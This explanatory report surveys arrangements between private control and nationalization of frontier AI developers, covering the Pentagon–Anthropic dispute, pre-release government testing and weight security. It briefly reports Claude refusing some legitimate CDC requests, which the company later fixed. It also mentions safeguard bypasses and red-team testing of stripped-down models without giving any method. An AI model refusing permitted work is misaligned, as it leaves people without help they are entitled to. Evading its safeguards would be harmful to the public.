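# Public–private arrangements for frontier AI development short of nationalization

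## What lies between private control and nationalization

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train them. In the United States, shareholders own all of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership and control. Supporters of nationalizing AI companies include the journalist Ackerman, whose *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes the technology as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer is among the firm opponents. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution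 brings calls for central management or state ownership, on much the same grounds each time.

Short of nationalization, private firms can keep building the models while the state buys from them, tests or licenses what they make, lends them computers, takes a stake in them, or keeps the right to take them over in an emergency. Most of these arrangements are older than AI, and American governments have used them for telephones, satellites, mortgages and nuclear weapons.

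### Ownership and control

Owning a company normally means having a claim on its profits and a say in what it does, but these rights can be held separately. A regulator who can close a plant has a large say in it but no claim on its profits, while a holder of non-voting shares has a claim on profits but no vote. Kim notes in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard* that proposals for AI firms now include both extremes: publicly held non-voting shares, and golden shares that would let governments veto decisions when public safety is at stake.

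China is a large-scale example of state control without ownership. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to seize its private labs because it can steer them through model registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power.

Control consists of separate decisions, and different parties can make each one. At present, the developer alone decides what to train and when. For example, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model weights and improve the model's alignment with its makers' intentions. The company did this on its own initiative, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and it could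 have gone ahead instead.

Custody of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matters more than it may seem, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and can retrain it to drop its refusals, without permission. Limits on use and release therefore bind only people who have to go through the holder. The podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is conjecture, but it illustrates how little legal ownership counts once a copy has been stolen.

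A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. Anthropic gave access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Customers do not always accept such limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may rule out military uses that the law allows.

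Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. Pre-release access lets a government body test a model before the public gets it but does not transfer that power. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel for pre-release access and rejected any system of licences or advance clearance, so release authority formally stayed with the developers. But the government also had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed they knew of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision,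 and it remained unclear afterwards who would have final authority next time.

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. If a model does more damage than the company can pay for, the remaining losses fall on the people harmed, or on taxpayers if the government helps them. This is one of the better arguments for giving the state a say in training and release, since the public is exposed to the worst losses whether or not it agreed to be. A state that pays for a developer's hardware or guarantees its debts also takes on losses, and it may get very little say in return.

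### When the contract leaves a question open

No contract or law can provide for everything. Residual control rights are the rights to decide whatever they leave unsettled. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of the firm on this idea, defining ownership of an asset as holding the residual control rights over it.

Suppose a defence ministry signs a three-year contract for a model to translate documents and plan supply convoys. The contract permits both uses and bars surveillance of citizens. A year later, a new version turns out to be good at guiding groups of drones, a use that nobody had in mind at the signing and the contract doesn't mention. Whether the ministry needs the developer's permission depends on the contract's terms and on who runs the model, even if the owner, payer and price are the same. If the contract allows only the listed uses and the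 model runs on the developer's servers, the ministry has to ask, and the developer can refuse or name a price. If the contract allows any lawful use and the ministry runs a copy on its own machines, it can go ahead without asking.

Gaps like this will be common with frontier AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then the contract may be a year old. A firm that holds the residual rights under its contract may also lose them by statute if the government is determined enough. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply in emergencies, to make developers share safety-test results, and officials might well turn to it again if a leading developer refused them.

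### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the group Convergence Analysis, proposed a name for the way they expected American control over AI to grow. Soft nationalization is a gradual rise in state control over AI companies without full ownership. They put it forward as a forecast and did not recommend it. Their essay sorts thirteen sets of policy levers into four families:

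- Management and governance: monitoring and inspections, permanent government liaisons inside the company, board seats, approval of executives, joint projects, and at the limit the merger of key teams into a federal agency.
- Operational control: limits on what developers may train, which customers they may serve, what uses they may allow and how much computing power they may use.
- Security and containment: security clearances for staff, classified research, compulsory cybersecurity, isolated test environments, and an off switch that a federal agency can use.
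- Financial ownership and control: minority stakes, golden shares, majority stakes, special taxes and caps on profit.

Most sets of policy levers range from mild to severe. To control training, a government might first require reports of large training runs, then approve each run in advance, then license developers, and finally ban training above some threshold. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to combine levers from several sets as circumstances change, and to go no further than its national security aims require.

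The essay gives several reasons for thinking that full nationalization is unlikely. Policymakers would fear losing the American lead, since a single state project would remove competitors, incentives and the current variety of approaches. Nationalization would also be hard to carry out. Several of the parent companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars when the essay appeared, and their AI labs are so bound up with the rest of their business that separating them would meet fierce legal and political resistance. The strongest argument, though, is that the government could probably get what it wants through clearances, reporting duties and limits on customers, which would leave it little reason to take on the cost of owning the companies.

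One reader objected that this treats AI as a normal technology. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how alarmed the government becomes, above all about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He expected a very worried government to get around the legal and economic obstacles, resulting in full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it in practice. Cheng and Katzke's side replied that ownership and control are different, that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, and that politics moves slowly enough for it to try many of the levers over several years before nationalizing.

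The disagreement is largely about what ownership would add. If officials can say in advance which decisions they care about, such as exports to China or the security of weights, a rule or a contract will cover them and ownership adds little. If they cannot, they need the residual rights, and owning the company is the most direct way to get them. Cheng and Katzke's answer seems to assume the first case. The reader's worry about superintelligence fits the second, where the obstacles they list look weaker because a government that feared losing control would give less weight to a trillion-dollar compensation bill.

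Events since then fit the forecast better than the reply, but they are a poor test of it. The Cairo Review essay argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. The likely order it gives is visibility through reporting and model evaluations, then conditional permission for certain deployments, then operational integration, with classified development work and government priority over capacity. Formal seizure comes only if these steps fail or a crisis breaks out. The Fable 5 restriction roughly fits the second stage. But Washington has not yet shown the kind of alarm the reader had in mind, and Wiblin describes President Trump as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation.

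Another reader questioned the term "soft nationalization," pointing out that most industries are subject to considerable regulation without anyone calling them softly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term does not suit many of their levers individually. It is a better description of a trend than of any one arrangement.

### Why the question is live

Private companies hold the leading models. In mid-November 2026, the newest listed in the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and two from Google. Governments have come to rely on such firms. In June, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was reported to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) explains that buying from private providers is the fastest way for a state to get AI,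 but that it deepens this reliance because it strengthens firms that are already dominant and can leave officials with too little understanding of the technology to bargain well or act without their contractors.

Fear of the models has grown along with reliance on them. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, so the state learned of a possible threat to its secrets from a private company. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

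Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed federal legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his plan would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, which would move release authority to the state in those cases. He still regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the large firms they are supposed to restrain.

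US arrangements so far are mostly voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and in October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the field. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor for model safety by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Developers keep the authority to release their models under all of these arrangements.

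Congress could change that. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. He thinks they could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but he expects it would be hard to get the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto.

### The arrangements side by side

The table sets out the main arrangements between private control and nationalization. Several have never applied to AI, so the release authority column lists the party that would hold that authority if a government used the arrangement in its usual form for a frontier model. A particular statute or contract could assign it to a different party.

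The last two columns matter because the party that can leave more easily has more bargaining power when an unforeseen question comes up. Ease of exit also changes over time. An agency that could easily cancel a contract in the first year may find by the fifth that its staff cannot work without the model.

| Arrangement | Owner | Payer | Release authority | Exit for the firm | Exit for the state |
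|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-security contract | Shareholders | The agency, for what it buys | Firm; the contract governs the agency's own use | Easy at first, harder as revenue comes to depend on it | Easy at first, harder as operations come to depend on it |
| Government testing before release | Shareholders | State and firm each cover their own costs | Firm, unless a law gives the tester a veto | Easy while testing is voluntary | Easy |
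| State-provided computing power | Shareholders own the firm; the state may own the machines | State, in whole or part | Firm, within the conditions attached | Easy unless its training depends on the machines | Easy, though past spending is gone |
| Licensed operator | Shareholders | Firm | Licensing authority | Only by giving up the activity | Can withdraw the licence; hard if there are few operators |
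| Regulated utility | Shareholders | Customers, at controlled prices | Firm, with the regulator's approval | Hard, because of the duty to serve | Hard, because the public relies on one supplier |
| Government-chartered corporation | Mainly shareholders | Investors and customers, sometimes with state backing | Company board, within its charter | Needs new legislation | Needs new legislation; markets may still expect a rescue |
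| Government equity stake | Shareholders and state | State, for its shares | Company board; the state has whatever votes its shares carry | Hard unless the state agrees to sell | Sale of the shares |
| Golden share | Shareholders, plus one special share for the state | Investors | Company board, subject to a veto on named decisions | Needs the state's consent | Easy; the state gives up the share |
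| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | State | State | State | Contractor can decline to renew | Can change contractor and keep the laboratory |
| Federally funded research and development center | Varies; a private body runs it | State | Sponsoring agency | Hard, since nearly all its work is for the state | Possible at renewal, with a loss of expertise |
| Step-in right | Shareholders | Firm, until the state steps in | Firm, then the state for a limited time | None once the state has stepped in | Must hand operations back when the time is up |

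## National-security contracts

Buying from a frontier developer is the simplest way for a state to influence it. A large buyer can attach terms to a purchase and threaten to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in 2026, and the two sides are still in court.

### How the Pentagon buys

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which generally requires them to invite competing bids, lets losing bidders protest, and can oblige a seller to open its cost records to government auditors. Many software companies find this more trouble than the sale is worth. Congress therefore lets some agencies sign "other transaction" agreements, which are binding but are neither procurement contracts nor grants, so most of the regulation doesn't apply to them. NASA received this power in 1958, and the Pentagon uses its own version mainly for research and prototypes. If a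 prototype works and its maker was chosen by competition, the Pentagon can give that company a production deal without inviting bids again.

The main attraction of these agreements is speed, along with the freedom to negotiate terms such as data rights and permitted uses. They also receive less outside scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests, will generally consider only whether the agency was entitled to use this kind of agreement. A company can keep its business plans and technical submissions exempt from public-records requests for five years.

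In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an other transaction agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for AI prototypes. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, but a ceiling is only the most an agency may spend. The amount it commits, called the obligation, can be far smaller. At signing, the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, the company would have received about $100 million a year.

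### What a developer gives up on a classified network

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms.

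Anthropic hands each model over to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it on prompts that resemble real tasks and decide whether to approve it. After that, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

So the developer loses most of the control it has over a public product. It still decides how to train the model and can ask the buyer to promise not to use it in certain ways. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was such a promise. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

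The Pentagon's preferred alternative is an "any lawful use" clause, which gives the government the residual control rights, including the right to decide which uses are lawful.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

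Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

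On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put the any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room for exceptions. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

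Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury and the State Department were among the agencies that quickly dropped Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

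OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The wording OpenAI later published allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep its own safeguards running and involve staff with security clearances. xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier, and Google reportedly agreed to similar wording in April.

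In a memo to employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". His complaint has some merit on weapons, because the limit depends partly on department policy, which the Pentagon writes and can change. But OpenAI's arrangement gives the company a technical presence while the model is in use, which Anthropic never had on these networks.

Michael has since said that Anthropic's restrictions cover much more than two uses. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in a November interview that the company would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. His account doesn't match the undisputed facts in the California case, where only mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained in contention.

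### Two statutes and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress intended it for products that a hostile party could tamper with, and the government normally applies it only to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
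|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Advance notice to the company | None | 30 days, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
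| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. She held that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252, that the government owed it a hearing before punishing it, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to forbid unrelated business with defence contractors. She also found that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for the company's public criticism. The administration's posts had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology before officials had done the paperwork. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

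The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case, and upheld it in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude," and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear further restrictions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant because the statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about § 3252, which Congress had worded more narrowly.

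The evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a deployed model is thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that, before the ruling, the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's control of training, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past cases in which Claude refused government requests. In one such case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

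Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. According to the National Law Review article, the majority's reading could reach ordinary commercial features. Under that reading, a software company that can push updates to a customer, or cut off one that fails to pay, would qualify as a risk.

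The two courts also disagree about why the government acted, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain this disagreement. Both considered that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly criticized it. The D.C. majority took this to show that the dispute was about the contract. Judge Lin concluded that officials could tolerate Anthropic's position in private but objected to its being made public. Her account better explains the timing and tone of the February announcements, but the majority has a point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it until it refused the clause.

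On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the designation does not cover the rest of the government.

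### Who decides what is lawful

The government's argument starts from democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. A company may criticize the government or decline its business, he writes, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when the military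 needs it.

Anthropic's side replies that sellers often refuse terms. A dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere, as the company's lawyer told the D.C. judges at a May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the government can punish a refusal by driving off the seller's other customers, the seller's consent means very little. Anthropic can also question whether "lawful" settles as much as the Pentagon suggests. It worried that the law permits too much surveillance because it took effect before anyone could analyse the records of millions of people cheaply.

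The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, Amodei offered to help it stop using Claude, and Thayer accepts that a company may turn the government down. They disagree about how far the government may go after a refusal. The government has a reasonable claim to keep Claude out of a contractor's weapons software, because cancelling its own purchases would leave the model inside products it buys from others. It has a much weaker claim to stop the same contractor from using Claude for payroll. Hegseth's February order covered both uses, and no court has upheld the wider ban.

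The arguments about democratic authority would be stronger if the Pentagon had asked Congress to settle the matter. An any-lawful-use clause that the department writes gives the power to its own officials and lawyers, who answer to elected leaders but work largely out of public view.

### When one buyer amounts to control

A company that depends on one buyer can lose control of its decisions even if its ownership doesn't change. Shipyards that build nuclear submarines have no other customer for them, so the Navy's requests are close to orders. Frontier developers depend much less on the government because they sell to businesses and consumers around the world, and $100 million a year in contract revenue is a small sum for the largest.

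Anthropic's case shows that the government's purchases themselves mattered little. The company lost its military contracts and kept its terms. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

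The danger to Anthropic was that it would lose other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm after the February orders. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made that estimate as a litigant, and nobody knows how accurate it was because the court's injunction in March prevented much of the harm.

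The ban's scope determined how much revenue it threatened. Suppose a developer gets 2% of its revenue from the Pentagon and another 30% from companies that hold Pentagon contracts, and a tenth of what those companies buy from it is for Pentagon work. A ban limited to Pentagon work would put 5% of its revenue at risk, while a ban on all dealings with Pentagon contractors would put 32% at risk, and few boards would hold out against that for long. A buyer effectively controls a company that cannot afford to refuse it, and the state can raise the cost of refusing by restricting the company's sales to others. The California ruling matters mainly because it blocked the wider ban.

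The government also depended on Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Officials kept working with the company on Mythos, which Michael described as a separate matter. This dependence made it hard for the government to walk away, which may explain why it turned to penalties.

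It is harder to judge whether the designation of Anthropic pushed other companies to accept the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted it in whole or in part, and the designation would give any company a reason to. But xAI agreed before the designation, and OpenAI may have wanted the business anyway. Several trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

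### Terms that outsiders can't check

Most of what the public knows about these contracts comes from the dispute. If Anthropic had accepted the clause quietly, its emails with Michael would never have become court exhibits, and few people would know what it had conceded. OpenAI chose which parts of its agreement to publish.

Secrecy also weakens the vendor's limits. A promise not to use a model for mass surveillance means little if nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it is being kept. On classified networks, Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the risk score that software there gave each one. Asking questions was also risky. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon counted this among its reasons for distrust, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

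Courts and Congress can investigate further, but the government controls much of the information they receive. Lawfare explained at the start of the dispute that § 3252 gives a company no chance to respond before its designation and bars judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The law allows a designation only when milder measures are not reasonably available, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not describe which ones the department had considered.

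## Joint safety institutes and government testing before release

Governments can learn what a model can do by buying it, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but some have set up public institutes to test models sooner, often before release. The two best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, so they can test unreleased models only by agreement.

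### Agreements and access

Both governments founded their institutes in 2023 as AI safety institutes and renamed them in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the American institute, CAISI, does much the same job as before, testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

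The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after release and do research with the developer. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's full ability. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it with them mainly measures how well it refuses. An attacker who bypasses the refusals, or removes them from stolen weights, can use that full ability. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done on classified systems.

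CAISI's announcement sets no minimum time for testing and does not name anyone who can veto publication. A developer that dislikes a report can still decline to share its next model. CAISI can report more freely on models it can get without the developer's cooperation. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download their weights.

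### A British evaluation and what came of it

In April 2026, within a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, the British institute published its own tests of the model's hacking skills. In some, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of these, which no model had solved before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems, but much weaker evidence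 that it could attack a bank.

The results supported Anthropic's earlier decision to limit access to the model. OpenAI had made more direct use of the institute's work in 2025, when British testers looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. They tested unreleased prototypes and models whose safeguards OpenAI had removed, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some of these reports led to engineering fixes, changes in policy enforcement, or further training of its filters, though the institute could not require the company to provide the access or make the changes.

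### The voluntary 30-day pathway

In early May 2026 the press reported that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) from the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

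The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a pathway with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of hacking ability. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
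3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government accepts duties of confidentiality and security in return.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners together. These organizations get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

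The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as press reports often say, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days would still comply. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and its threshold concerns only hacking, although CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. The order never names CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

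Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as authority for a licensing system, but it does not change their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had made a voluntary process compulsory could not sue under the order.

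The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline for the framework, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition from the left and the right has called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom were left out of the preview.

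Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the testing procedure. Small developers need to know whom to approach and how long an answer takes, and publishing that information wouldn't help attackers.

### GPT-5.6 as a test of "voluntary"

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before officials had finished the framework. It had been briefing the government for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

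On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the government's role differently in public and in private. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a staff memo reported by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Fortune (2026) called the result an improvised licensing regime. Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out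 of GPT‑5.6*).

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a single source told Axios that the administration had cleared a wide release. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview.

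OpenAI says its cooperation was voluntary, and legally it was, since no published rule would have stopped it from launching on 26 June. But earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export controls to impose the restriction on Fable 5, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. The request worked much as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic, because the government had power over the rest of the company's business.

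The 13-day delay was short, and the extra testing may have been worth it, but the way officials imposed the delay is harder to defend. Under the order, developers and the government are supposed to choose partners together, but for GPT-5.6 the government approved a list. Nobody published the standard the model had to meet or an end date for the limits. Even a licensing authority, which can refuse permission, normally has to give reasons that the applicant can challenge.

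### Protection against other states

Developers have the most reason to want the state's help with security. In 2024 the research organization RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
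| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

RAND concluded that no company was likely to reach security level 5 without help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that they cannot share with staff who lack clearances. A company that counts only its own losses will also spend too little on guarding the weights, because if another state steals a model, the developer loses some sales but its whole country may face an opponent with the same capabilities.

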